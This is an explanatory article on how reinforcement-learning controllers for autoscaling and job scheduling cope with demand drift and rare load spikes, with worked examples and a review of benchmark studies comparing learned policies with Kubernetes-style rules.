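# Reinforcement-learning controllers under changing demand and rare load spikes

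## What does it mean for a learned controller to meet demand it was not trained on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Researchers have applied it to systems that must match supply to demand, such as the servers behind a website, the stock in a warehouse or the flows on a power grid. A learned controller adjusts these systems using a policy, a rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. Training produces this policy, whereas people write the formula for a rule-based controller.

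Most live systems still use rules rather than learned controllers. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, observe that after more than a decade of research, operators do not use reinforcement learning at scale to run their services. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services on groups of machines, includes a simple rule for adjusting capacity, and according to *ScaleBench* (2026), its users commonly rely on it.

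Interest in better controllers is largely financial. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that a worldwide cloud service would save about $100 million a year by cutting fragmentation (capacity stranded in pieces too small to use) by 1%. In stock control, missing a surge empties shelves and loses sales, while overreacting leaves goods that nobody buys. Electricity supply has the least room for error, because generation has to match consumption from second to second and a shortfall can force operators to disconnect customers.

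### One autoscaler, step by step

An autoscaler adds or removes replicas, which are running copies of a service that can each handle a limited number of requests per second. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated an autoscaler in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, and the simulation contains all the basic parts of a reinforcement-learning problem.

Every 15 seconds the controller receives the *state*, here six numbers: processor use, memory use, request rate, the delay that 95% of requests stay under, the share of requests that fail, and the number of replicas. It then picks an *action*, which is to change the number of replicas by −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2. After that comes the *reward*:

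reward = −(0.01 × replicas + 1 × violation)

The last term is 1 if a service-level violation occurred during the step, meaning that the service broke its promised limit on delay or errors, and 0 otherwise. In this study, a violation occurs when delay passes a threshold or more than 5% of requests fail. One violation carries the same penalty as running 100 replicas for one step. The designers chose this ratio, and it largely determines how much spare capacity a trained policy will keep.

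The standard rule in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* runs every 15 seconds by default. It multiplies the current number of replicas by the ratio of measured load to target load and rounds up. Ten replicas at 84% processor use, with a target of 70%, become twelve. As *VERA* (2026) points out, threshold rules like this react only after load has crossed a limit. Each decision about capacity also changes the conditions for the next one. A new replica costs money from the start but helps only once it is running, so a controller that maximized only its next reward would never order one in advance.

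Training therefore maximises the *expected discounted return*:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten minutes (40 steps) away counts about two thirds as much as an immediate one. E is an average over all the ways events might unfold.

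The average in the formula covers only the traffic simulated in training. Zhang and colleagues trained each policy for 50,000 steps of 15 seconds, or nearly nine days of simulated traffic, during which the request rate wandered at random between 30 and 250 a minute. The training distribution is the range and pattern of situations in training, together with how often each one came up. Demand that the policy "was not trained on" lies outside that distribution, or was so rare in it that it hardly affected the score.

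### Demand comes from outside

The controller chooses the number of replicas but does not control how many people visit the site. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this with a model in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and an outside input. The input's probability distribution does not depend on the action.

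One example is a program that sends each arriving job to one of two servers. If it makes the right choice and a burst of large jobs follows, the queues grow and the return is poor. If a light stream of jobs follows the same choice, the return is better than average. This difference comes mostly from the jobs that arrive later, and a learning program needs many noisy trials to discover that.

The same holds for an autoscaler. Suppose a controller has ten replicas that can each serve 100 requests a second, and it removes two when the load is 700 a second. If the load stays the same, the remaining eight can serve it and the owner saves money. If the load triples in the next minute, the removal adds 200 requests a second to the shortfall. The state and the action are the same in both cases. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) conclude more generally in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning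 in Time-Varying Systems* that the best sequence of actions differs from one workload to the next.

Treating demand as independent of the controller's actions is a useful approximation, although visitors to an overloaded site do press reload, which adds to the load. Sinclair and colleagues note that if actions do not influence demand, and engineers know how the rest of the system responds, they can replay recorded demand against any policy and calculate how it would have performed. This makes it easy to test policies on any kind of demand that has been recorded.

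### Drift, cycles, rare events and unseen events

Demand is non-stationary when its statistical pattern changes over time, and it can change in several ways.

Slow drift is the mildest kind of change. If a shop's traffic grows by 3% a month, no single day looks unusual, but after two years the shop has twice the visitors, and the policy may be working at loads absent from its training. As Khilji and colleagues note, the usual learning methods assume a process that stays the same or drifts slowly, so their assumptions are closer to slow drift than to abrupt change.

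Demand that follows a recurring cycle changes constantly, but the changes repeat, so a controller can be trained on them. Sinclair and colleagues describe requests for virtual machines (rented slices of a physical server) that rise and fall daily and weekly, with extreme short-term swings on top. Training on whole weeks covers these cycles, but a policy trained only on Monday to Friday meets new demand on its first Saturday.

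For rare events there is a formal definition, from Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. At each step the system behaves normally with probability 1 − ε, and with a small probability ε it jumps into a separate set of states:

chance of next state = (1 − ε) × f(next state, given state and action) + ε × g(next state, given state)

The normal behaviour, f, depends on the action, but the rare behaviour, g, does not, so the controller can neither cause the event nor prevent it. The definition also requires the event to have a large effect on the expected return, which excludes rare but harmless events. Frank and colleagues give a failed link in a computer network as one example. For an autoscaler, a yearly sale that triples a shop's traffic would qualify. They assume that engineers know ε, for instance from failure records, and have a simulator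 in which they can raise it. Engineers need to raise it because, at one step every 15 seconds, a year has about 2.1 million steps, so a 50,000-step training run would include a once-a-year event only about one time in forty.

An unseen event appears in neither the training data nor the simulator, so there is no ε to raise and no g to draw from. When Michael Jackson died in 2009, 15% of Wikipedia's traffic went to the article about him and 22% of all messages on Twitter mentioned him at the peak. Google at first mistook the surge for an automated attack. Bodík, Fox and colleagues (2010) reported these details in *Characterizing, Modeling, and Generating Workload Spikes for Stateful Services* and built a generator that can produce artificial surges of the same kind.

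As that generator shows, whether an event is rare or unseen depends on what engineers have put into the simulator. Once they add a celebrity's death, later events of that kind count as rare rather than unseen. The distinction still matters in practice because engineers can train a policy in advance only on events the simulator includes. Protection against unseen events has to come from learning during operation, or from detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing control to a simple rule or a person.

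Real demand does not fit neatly into these four cases. Hamadanian and colleagues plotted the request rates of three services at a large web company and found changes that were smooth, abrupt or without any discernible pattern. In a later paper, *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (2024), Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues add that there may be no clear boundary between one pattern and the next, and they include supply-chain demand among their examples.

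### What can be new about a spike

It is natural to think of an unfamiliar spike as one that is higher than any before it. Height is only part of the matter. Bodík and colleagues measured how spikes differ:

| Spike | Volume at peak, relative to start | Steepest rise per minute | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football match, World Cup 1998 site | 5.0 times | 8.7% | about 3 hours |
| Student's photo page at Berkeley | 2.4 times | 25.4% | about 17 hours |
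| Berkeley paper mentioned on Slashdot | 0.97 times | 7.0% | about 13 hours |
| Advertising campaign on a shopping site | 1.1 times | 2.9% | about 5 days |
| Wikipedia after Michael Jackson's death | 1.05 times | 0.09% | over 26 hours |
| Twitter during Obama's inauguration | about 5 times | about 140% | not given |

Two of these events increased the total load about fivefold, and three barely changed it. During the advertising campaign, volume rose by only 13%, but a single merchant drew 56% of the requests at the peak. Bodík and colleagues call such a shift in what people request a data spike. Adding replicas may not help, since the popular data can sit on a single machine until somebody copies it elsewhere. None of the six numbers in Zhang and colleagues' state describes the mix of requests, so their controller would detect a data spike only through side effects such as longer delays.

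Load can also change at a speed that is new to a controller, even when the load level is familiar. One of the six load patterns in that benchmark is a sudden spike from 80 requests a minute to 240 and back. The random traffic used for training ranged up to 250, so it covered the height of the spike, but it contained few or no jumps that large because a random walk seldom moves that far in one step. *KIS-S* (2025) also tests for shape, using separate ramp, spike, periodic and random patterns. The duration of a surge affects when replicas should be removed, and a policy trained only on one-hour surges may remove them far too early in a surge that lasts five days.

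Load spikes from scheduled events tend to be easier for a controller to handle. Among the most popular Twitter topics of 2009, Halloween climbed to 7.1% of messages without gaining more than one percentage point in any hour, while the death of the actor Patrick Swayze went from nothing to its peak of 9.7% within one hour. Bodík and colleagues found more generally that expected spikes are smaller and rise more slowly than unexpected ones.

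### A worked example

In an invented example, ten replicas each serve 100 requests per second, for a total capacity of 1,000. Load jumps instantly from 700 to 2,100 requests per second. The controller starts adding replicas immediately but can add at most two every 15 seconds, the same limit as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Each new replica takes 60 seconds to start. Requests beyond capacity wait in a queue, and no client abandons a request.

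Nothing improves for the first minute because the replicas already requested are still starting. After that, two more come into service every 15 seconds.

| Seconds after the jump | Replicas serving | Shortfall per second | Added to the backlog | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 10 | 2,100 − 1,000 = 1,100 | 1,100 × 60 = 66,000 | 66,000 |
| 60–75 | 12 | 900 | 900 × 15 = 13,500 | 79,500 |
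| 75–90 | 14 | 700 | 700 × 15 = 10,500 | 90,000 |
| 90–105 | 16 | 500 | 500 × 15 = 7,500 | 97,500 |
| 105–120 | 18 | 300 | 300 × 15 = 4,500 | 102,000 |
| 120–135 | 20 | 100 | 100 × 15 = 1,500 | 103,500 |

At 135 seconds the twenty-first and twenty-second replicas start serving, capacity reaches 2,200 requests per second, and the backlog stops growing at 103,500 requests. A request that joins the queue then waits about 47 seconds (103,500 ÷ 2,200). If the controller stops at 22 replicas, spare capacity is only 100 requests per second, and the queue takes another 17 minutes to clear.

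If the controller responds late, each 15 seconds of initial delay pushes back the whole schedule and prolongs the worst stretch by 15 seconds, adding 1,100 × 15 = 16,500 requests to the peak. If the policy did nothing for four steps because nothing in its training resembled the jump, the peak would reach 169,500 requests.

Most of the backlog comes from the time new replicas take to start. The default limit in Kubernetes is looser and allows a controller to double the number of replicas or add four, whichever is more, every 15 seconds. A controller that scaled up as fast as this limit allows would have 20 replicas running after a minute and more 15 seconds later, but its backlog would still peak at 66,000 + 1,500 = 67,500. To avoid any backlog under the stricter limit, the controller would have to request its first new replicas 135 seconds before the jump, which is feasible only if the jump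 is expected, as with a scheduled sale.

An instantaneous tripling is also harsher than what Bodík and colleagues recorded. At the pace of the student's photo page, a load of 700 requests per second would grow by about 180 each minute. The spare capacity of 300 would last about 100 seconds, which is longer than a replica takes to start, so no queue would form if the controller began adding replicas at once. At the pace of the inauguration, the spare capacity would last 18 seconds. These speeds are uncertain because the inauguration figure is an estimate from a published chart, and the other traces are averages over five minutes or, for Wikipedia, an hour, which would make a jump within a few seconds look gradual.

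## Why does a policy trained on ordinary demand fail in a spike?

Even a perfect policy would let a queue build up when load triples without warning, but a policy trained on ordinary demand can do much worse. Five causes contribute, and fixing one often doesn't help with another.

### The spike may never occur in training

Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are separate runs of simulated traffic, lasting perhaps an hour each. If a spike occurs in an episode with probability p, and the episodes are independent, the chance that all N of them miss it is

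(1 − p)^N

With a spike probability of p = 0.001 per episode and N = 1,000 episodes, about 37% of training runs would contain no spike. Reducing that share to 5% takes about 3,000 episodes per run, and 1% takes about 4,600.

Another 37% of the runs with 1,000 episodes contain exactly one spike. The controller can learn little from it, because it sees only what followed the actions it took and not what other actions would have done. An autoscaler with five possible actions would need 50 spikes to try each action ten times at the onset, which would take 50,000 episodes on average.

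The formula also assumes fresh traffic in every episode. If engineers train on the same year of recordings a hundred times, N grows but the number of distinct spikes does not. If an event is not in the recordings, its p is zero, so the chance of missing it is 1 however long training lasts.

### Rare events carry little weight

A policy can fail to prepare for an event even when the event occurs often in training. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies servers placed close to mobile users, where a controller decides which server should run each user's service and where to keep a backup. The paper gives 0.01 as an example of the chance that a server fails in the next time slot. At that rate, only about one 1,000-slot training run in 23,000 would contain no failure. Siew, Sharma and colleagues argue that a learning program may still miss the importance of failures, because it relies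 on past rewards and few of those involve a failure. Their method uses importance sampling to make failures more frequent in simulation.

The average return weights the loss from an event by its probability. Suppose the jump to 2,100 requests per second in the earlier ten-replica example happens once a year. Running eleven extra replicas all year would absorb it. At the benchmark's price of 0.01 per replica per step, they would cost about 231,000 over the year's 2.1 million steps. Without them, the overload lasts about 78 steps, and at a penalty of 1 per step the total penalty is 78. A policy that keeps no reserve is therefore optimal under the objective its designers set. They would have to raise the penalty almost 3,000-fold to make the reserve worthwhile.

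Reacting quickly once the spike begins is different, because it doesn't lower the return on ordinary days. It does raise the average return, but only slightly. Waiting one minute before adding replicas would prolong the overload by about 48 steps, so a policy that reacts promptly gains 48 in return a year. The ten ordinary replicas subtract about 210,000 a year. Training therefore has to find an improvement of roughly one part in 4,400 amid the random variation in ordinary traffic.

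*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2021) tested how well different training methods cope with such scarce signals, using a task unrelated to servers. At each step, an agent met a possible partner, who was willing to cooperate with probability p. The reward was zero if the partner was unwilling, whatever the agent did. When a partner was willing, the agent could accept the offer, which ended the episode, or wait for a better one. The highest possible reward was 50.

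They compared two ways of searching for a policy. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a gradient method that researchers also use for autoscalers. It calculates from each batch of experience how to shift the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The second, CMA-ES, is a gradient-free evolution strategy. It creates 14 variants of the policy, runs each for a whole episode, and draws the next 14 from around the best of them.

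When every partner was willing, the methods performed about equally well, with median rewards between 45.6 and 47.6. When only one in ten was willing, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO averaged 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one. Most of PPO's learning steps then contained no reward, so they gave poor information about how to adjust the network. Many of the small networks ended up accepting any partner.

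This supports the idea that rarity itself harms gradient methods, since meetings with willing partners were otherwise unchanged. It is weaker evidence that direct search would help an autoscaler, because Ecoffet and colleagues lengthened the episodes as willing partners became rarer, so that a full-length episode still contained about 100 of them. If a spike occurs in one episode out of a thousand, nearly every comparison between variants is based on ordinary demand, and CMA-ES has no more information about spikes than PPO does.

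### Outside the training range, no data constrain the output

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training sets to fit the examples. The formula still gives an output for inputs outside the range of those examples, but training has not corrected its outputs there.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, they found that such a network's output soon becomes a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero), often just beyond the training data. They proved this for a very wide two-layer network and observed it in experiments with other shapes. The networks they trained failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training data.

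Queueing delay at high load is hard to extrapolate from delay at lower loads. In the simplest textbook model, a server that can handle 100 requests per second has an average delay of 20 milliseconds at 50 requests per second and 50 milliseconds at 80. A straight line through those two points predicts a delay of 69 milliseconds at 99 requests per second, but the model gives 1,000 milliseconds.

Extrapolation can also make a policy more confident in a wrong action. In the training traffic that Zhang and colleagues used, the request rate never exceeded 250 a minute, so once it reached that level it could only stay there or fall. A policy might reasonably learn to hold the number of replicas steady under high load because the load is about to pass. Suppose its score for holding exceeds its score for adding two replicas by 1.0 at a rate of 200 and by 1.5 at 250. If that lead keeps growing linearly,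 it reaches 6.5 at a rate of 750. Policies commonly turn scores into probabilities through exponentials, so the odds in favour of holding would rise from about 4.5 to 1 at the edge of the training range to 665 to 1 in the spike. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes as established the result that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

These results come from networks that fit known functions or classify examples, not from autoscaling policies, so they show what can happen but not how often. Other types of unit behave differently. A network of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, tends towards a constant output instead of a sloping line, which is no safer unless that constant is the right action.

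Sometimes preprocessing removes information about the size of a spike before the input reaches the policy. Engineers often rescale inputs to a standard range and clip whatever falls outside it. If 30 requests a minute becomes 0 and 250 becomes 1, spikes to 750 and 2,500 are both clipped to 1. The policy receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot respond differently, whatever demand it was trained on.

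Some measurements stop rising once the service is saturated, so they don't show how large a spike is. Ten fully loaded replicas show 100% processor use whether the load is three times normal or ten times, and the number of completed requests levels off when the service reaches capacity. A fixed rule based on processor use has the same limitation. With a target of 70%, the Kubernetes formula increases ten saturated replicas to fifteen in either case, and it has to be applied repeatedly to reach the number needed.

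### Late and missing measurements

A controller can also act on measurements that no longer describe the system. In the ten-replica example, measurements that arrive 30 seconds late add 33,000 requests to the peak backlog. Averaging can hide a short spike. If load rises from 700 to 2,100 requests per second for one minute, the five-minute average is 980, just below the service's capacity of 1,000. Overload may also interrupt monitoring, and a program that fills gaps with the last known value will report normal load.

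Asadi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers*, tested two autoscalers trained with PPO on real and synthetic workloads, and found unstable policies and worse performance. They trace this to three conditions that break the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning: workloads and the system drift away from what the policy learned, measurements arrive late or are unreliable, and the software that manages the servers interferes. This interference makes it hard to tell what an action achieved. For example, if the software moves a replica to a faster machine just after the policy has added another, the delay falls and the policy may be rewarded for an improvement it did not cause.

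Asadi and colleagues conclude that autoscaling is *partially observable*, meaning that the controller's measurements do not fully determine the state of the system. Two situations that need opposite actions can produce identical readings. For example, a load of 900 requests per second might be the start of a surge or the end of one. Two autoscalers trained by the same method are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole field, but *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar obstacles for services that run language models, where communication bottlenecks can shift faster than the controller can react.

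Memory can resolve some of this ambiguity by letting the policy distinguish 900 after 700 from 900 after 1,100. *A Deep Recurrent-Reinforcement Learning Method for Intelligent AutoScaling of Serverless Functions* (2023) added a memory component to a PPO policy and found that it captured the changing conditions better than PPO alone. Threshold-based rules struggled to keep up with the incoming load in the same tests. But each training episode lasted only five minutes, with a decision every 30 seconds. In the ten-replica example, the backlog takes another 17 minutes to clear after it peaks, so a five-minute training episode would finish before the event ended.

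### Each mistake leads to a less familiar state

A small rise in demand can push the system far outside the conditions seen in training. Suppose load settles at 1,050 requests per second, 5% above the service's capacity, and the policy leaves the number of replicas unchanged. The queue grows by 50 requests every second. After ten minutes it holds 30,000 requests, and a new one waits about 30 seconds. If waits in training never exceeded two seconds, this delay is at least fifteen times as long as any in the training data. The policy's response to such a delay is untested. It may leave the number of replicas unchanged again, in which case the wait reaches about a minute after another ten minutes.

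A controller's actions can add to the load as well as fail to relieve it. Hamadanian and colleagues studied a controller that sends a duplicate of a request to another server if the first has not answered within a time limit. This avoids long waits when the service is lightly loaded. If the service runs at 60% of capacity and one request in ten is duplicated, the load rises to 66%. At 80% of capacity, with half the requests passing the time limit, the duplicates push the load to 120%, making even more requests late. Hamadanian and colleagues found that a policy trained beforehand performed poorly under a workload very different from those it was trained on. When they let a policy learn on the running system without safeguards, the delay of the slowest requests could grow without limit. That policy was still trying out actions, so some of the damage came from experimenting rather than from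 unfamiliar demand.

Successful training can make a policy worse at handling spikes. As the policy gets better at ordinary demand, it causes fewer long queues, so later training contains fewer examples of recovering from them. The policy may then forget what it learned from its early mistakes.

### Which causes more data can cure

More data can fix a lack of exposure to spikes if engineers can produce it. In a simulator, they can run 50,000 episodes or make spikes more frequent. With only recordings, they have to wait for real spikes, and by the time a service has been through ten yearly sales, its early records may describe software that no longer exists. More data can also widen the range of loads a policy is trained on to include, for example, a threefold spike, but larger spikes will still fall outside it. Long queues are easier to supply because a simulated episode can start with 30,000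 requests already waiting.

No amount of data changes the weight of a rare event in the objective. Unlimited experience would make the estimate of the yearly loss of 78 more precise, but training would still not favor spending 231,000 to prevent it. Designers have to change the penalty or stop judging the policy by its average result. Clipped inputs and late measurements also require changes to the system, such as a wider scale, a faster monitor or a policy with memory. Asadi and colleagues similarly call for designs that model missing information and changing conditions, instead of relying on better algorithms alone.

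### Policies that extrapolate and rules that fail

A learned controller does not necessarily fail as soon as load leaves the training range. Xu and colleagues proved that their networks can learn to continue a straight-line relationship correctly when the training data are varied enough. The relationship between load and the number of replicas a service needs is often nearly a straight line, since three times the load needs roughly three times the replicas.

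The training data are varied enough only if they extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger in the experiments where one input stayed constant or some inputs took only positive values. If an autoscaler's training traffic never caused a failed request, its input for failed requests stayed constant at zero. Request rates are never negative, so engineers would at least have to subtract the average before training.

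The choice of inputs and actions can make spikes easier to handle. If the policy receives load per replica instead of total load, a service with 100 replicas and 7,000 requests per second looks the same as one with ten replicas and 700. Xu and colleagues found more generally that networks extrapolate better when designers build a problem's known nonlinearities into the inputs or the network structure. Limiting the actions can also help. If a controller can add at most two replicas per step, the right response to a large overload is to add two, whether load has tripled or risen tenfold. Clipping then does little harm during scale-up, provided the policy has learned to keep adding replicas for as long as the overload lasts.

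Late measurements can make fixed rules fail too. Khilji and colleagues delayed the measurements by ten seconds for a published learned autoscaler and for the simple threshold rule supplied with its simulator. The rule removed replicas in response to old, low readings, then added them again after the service became overloaded. The number of replicas swung between its minimum and maximum, and load repeatedly reached about three times what the running replicas could handle. Over 30 stretches of the workload, the learned controller did better than the rule by an average of 965 cost units.

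Most of that advantage disappeared against a rule modelled on the Kubernetes autoscaler, which ignores deviations of less than 10% from its target and waits five minutes before removing replicas. The learned controller was only 23 units better than this rule, and it was 32 units worse than the same rule without the delay. Zhang and colleagues cite poorly tuned rules as one reason published comparisons contradict each other.

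The learned controller in Khilji and colleagues' test also kept learning while it ran. When they froze its policy, its cost under the ten-second delay was 234 units higher than even the simple threshold rule's. With no delay, the frozen version's cost was already about three times the original's, so the late measurements alone do not explain its poor result.

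## How have learned controllers performed when demand changed?

Tests of learned controllers under changed demand have given conflicting results. In some, the learned controller handled bursts better than a rule did, but in others most of its advantage disappeared when researchers compared it with a better rule. Very few tests included kinds of demand that were absent from training.

### Six algorithms and one rule

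Zhang and colleagues built the autoscaling benchmark RLScale-Bench because earlier studies had conflicting results. Some reported that reinforcement learning saved 30%, while others found that rule-based controllers did about as well. The team trained each of six algorithms five times, changing only the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). All thirty policies had the same network size, reward and training length, and trained on the same load pattern, the random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute.

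Each policy then ran for a simulated hour on each of six load patterns, without further training. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the Kubernetes rule with a target of 70% processor use, and a controller that picked actions at random. The table shows average service-level violations ± the standard deviation across five runs for the three least steady patterns.

| Controller | Random walk, 30–250 (used in training) | Bursts, 50–300 | Sudden spike, 80–240–80 | Cost on bursts, relative to the rule |
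|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 | – |
| PPO | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 19.1 ± 17.8 | +24% |
| A2C | 12.9 ± 12.6 | 12.4 ± 5.7 | 23.3 ± 21.4 | +52% |
| DQN | 31.2 ± 31.1 | 17.4 ± 11.1 | 32.5 ± 31.7 | +16% |
| SAC | 1.9 ± 2.5 | 8.1 ± 7.5 | 18.9 ± 24.6 | +48% |
| Random actions | 115.7 ± 47.9 | 33.4 ± 40.1 | 68.8 ± 51.3 | +136% |

The other three patterns were a constant load, a ten-minute cycle and a slow ramp. Neither the rule nor PPO had any violations on these, but PPO cost between 18% and 41% more than the rule.

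During bursts, all four learned controllers in the table had fewer violations than the rule. PPO's average has a standard error of about 2.5, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain its 16.3 gap from the rule. The bursts reached 300 requests a minute, a fifth above the highest load in training, so the policies handled loads modestly above their training range.

PPO cost 24% more than the rule because it ran roughly half a replica more on average, or about 130 extra replica-steps over the hour. The reward treats one violation as equal to 100 replica-steps, so the extra replicas were equivalent to 1.3 violations, while PPO avoided 16. PPO was clearly the better controller on bursts by its designers' standard, but an operator who cares more about the bill than about delays would still choose the rule.

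The two remaining algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, did not learn to follow demand. All five DDPG policies settled on a single replica whatever the load. TD3 averaged 60% as many violations as DDPG on every pattern. That ratio and TD3's costs would both be consistent with three of its policies staying at one replica and the other two staying at the maximum of ten.

Both algorithms output a number between −1 and 1, which the benchmark sorts into five bins, one for each allowed change in replicas. Zhang and colleagues blame this sorting because a small change in the output usually leaves it in the same bin, so the reward does not change and the algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust. They conclude that algorithms that choose directly among the five actions are better suited to the task. But SAC's output is sorted into the same bins, and SAC had the fewest violations on bursts. Zhang and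 colleagues also concede that 50,000 steps may have been too few for this group.

### The sudden spike

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that the rule trails the best learned agents on both bursts and the sudden spike. Their averages support this only for bursts. On the spike, the rule averaged 15.0 violations and the best learned controller, SAC, averaged 18.9. The standard errors are about 8 for PPO and 11 for SAC, so the difference between either controller and the rule could be due to chance. Some individual policies probably beat the rule.

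The spike was new to the policies only in shape, not in height, and it was also a small task. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for processor use:

processor use (%) = 5 + 0.7 × (requests per minute ÷ replicas)

At 80 requests a minute, one replica runs at 61%, and the rule makes no change. When load jumps to 240, that replica saturates at 100%, and the rule calculates 1 × 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43, which it rounds up to two. Two replicas run at 89%, so the next calculation gives 2.54, which rounds up to three. Three replicas run at 61%, so the rule adds no more. If new replicas start work at once, the rule has adapted after two adjustments, or 30 seconds. A learned controller can add two replicas in a single step, so the learned controllers could have beaten the rule on this spike, but on average they did not.

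Several of the numbers published by Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent. They count a violation for each step with excessive delay or errors, and a run has only 240 steps, yet DDPG averaged 988.6 violations on the ramp. One replica running for 240 steps at the stated price of $0.01 should cost $2.40, but the cost table lists $0.0011. The rule's results do not vary across its five runs, although each run supposedly had different random noise.

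The delay formula is also a problem because it gives 466 milliseconds for a single replica at 300 requests a minute, the heaviest load. That is below the 500-millisecond limit, so the formula alone would produce no violations. The violations must come from an additional overload penalty, which Zhang and colleagues describe without giving its equation. The absolute numbers are unusable, but comparisons between controllers still hold if every count and every cost is off by a constant factor. PPO's advantage on bursts would survive a fourfold overcount, since it would still avoid about four violations at a cost equal to that of 1.3 violations.

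### A rule without a waiting period

Zhang and colleagues stress that a fair test needs a well-adjusted rule, and they call theirs calibrated, but it lacks Kubernetes's standard five-minute wait before removing replicas.

Waiting before removing replicas matters most when load comes in bursts. By the published formulas, a burst from 50 to 300 requests a minute takes the rule from one replica to four in three adjustments. When load falls back to 50, each of the four replicas runs at about 14%, the rule calculates that 0.79 replicas are needed, and the service is back to one replica 15 seconds later. The next burst starts from one replica again. With a five-minute wait, all four replicas would still be running if another burst came within that time, and each would be 58% busy at the burst's peak.

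The wait would make the rule more reliable but also more expensive, so its absence may partly explain why the rule cost less and had more violations on bursts. The random controller's result supports this explanation. It had only slightly more violations on bursts than the rule (33.4 versus 30.0) because it tended to have more replicas running.

### Three published controllers, tested again

Khilji and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule can matter. They tested three well-known learned controllers: DeepRM, which packs computing jobs onto a cluster; Decima, which schedules jobs made of many dependent stages; and the autoscaler by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini from the late-measurement test described earlier. They subjected each to late measurements, larger jobs, and small deliberate distortions of the policy's inputs.

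Khilji and colleagues pre-registered the study, writing down their predictions, measures and statistical tests before running the disturbed trials. For each of the nine combinations of controller and disturbance, they predicted that the learned controller would do worse than the conventional method that came with its software. Seven of the nine predictions failed.

This result is less favorable to learned controllers than it sounds, because the predictions concerned which controller would be ahead under the disturbance, not which would lose more because of it. DeepRM, for example, was measured on average slowdown, the time a job takes relative to its ideal duration. Before any disturbance, its average slowdown was 24.5 lower than the conventional scheduler's. Distorting its inputs changed its preferred action in about 70% of situations but only reduced its lead to 23.6, so DeepRM was still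 ahead and the prediction failed. Both successful predictions concerned the autoscaler, which in ordinary conditions was already 85.8 cost units behind the rule it was compared with and fell a little further behind under two of the disturbances.

When measurements arrived late, all three learned controllers beat the methods supplied with them, but there is reason to doubt each margin. The autoscaler's 965-unit lead nearly disappeared against the rule modelled on Kubernetes. To check that this result did not depend on a lucky setting of the rule, Khilji and colleagues tried eight versions of it, with four targets for processor use, each with and without the five-minute wait. The learned autoscaler never led by more than 62 units, and it lost to every version with a target of 60% or higher.

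Part of DeepRM's lead came from how the test handled outdated decisions. When a delayed decision no longer made sense, the rival scheduler did nothing, which happened in 69% of steps. Letting it place a suitable job instead cut DeepRM's lead by 63%. Decima's result depended on the size of the delay. It led comfortably in the main test, but when the delay setting was reduced to a quarter of the main test's value, the conventional scheduler won 24 of 30 runs.

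Decima is known for a reported 21% improvement over tuned scheduling rules on a real cluster. Khilji and colleagues could not repeat that comparison because the published software includes neither the cluster setup nor the strongest of those rules. Decima was 3.0% better than the best conventional method the software does include, which divides the machines among jobs and never reallocates them.

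They then added a scheduler that always serves the job with the least remaining work, which they describe as a stronger baseline. Decima beat it too, and under every disturbance its margin over this scheduler was larger than its margin over the fixed division. With larger jobs, Decima led this scheduler by about 410,000 units of completion time and the fixed division by about 8,000. If both comparisons used the same jobs, this scheduler was weaker than the fixed division, and these tests have not yet compared Decima with a strong baseline.

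The autoscaler's penalty score combines missed service targets, resources and the number of changes it makes, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so frequent changes barely affect it. In ordinary conditions the learned controller made about 1,500 changes in each stretch of the workload, compared with 56 for the simple threshold rule. Many operators would object to a controller that restarts parts of the service 27 times as often. Raising the weight on changes to 0.30 increased the rule's lead from 99 units to 487.

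Khilji and colleagues attribute weak comparisons to publishing incentives. Researchers get published by beating a benchmark, so they tend to compare a new method with whatever is easy to run, and reviewers accept these comparisons. They point to a similar pattern in recommender systems, where most published neural methods failed to beat properly tuned older ones.

### Larger jobs rather than more of them

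The second disturbance was a change in demand, though of an unusual kind. Khilji and colleagues changed how much work each job brought and left the rate at which jobs arrived alone. For DeepRM and the autoscaler, they replaced an exponential distribution of job durations with a Pareto distribution, which has a *heavy tail*: very long jobs are far more common. For a Pareto distribution with the exponent they used, 1.5, the chance that a job exceeds ten times the average duration is

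(1/30)^1.5 ≈ 0.006

or about one job in 164. With an exponential distribution of the same average, it is about one in 22,000. For Decima, they gave more weight to the large, many-stage jobs found in records from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Long jobs hurt the conventional scheduler more than DeepRM's policy, whose lead grew from 24.5 to 91.8. Decima stayed ahead on average, but it won only 16 of 30 runs, and most of its average lead came from a few large wins.

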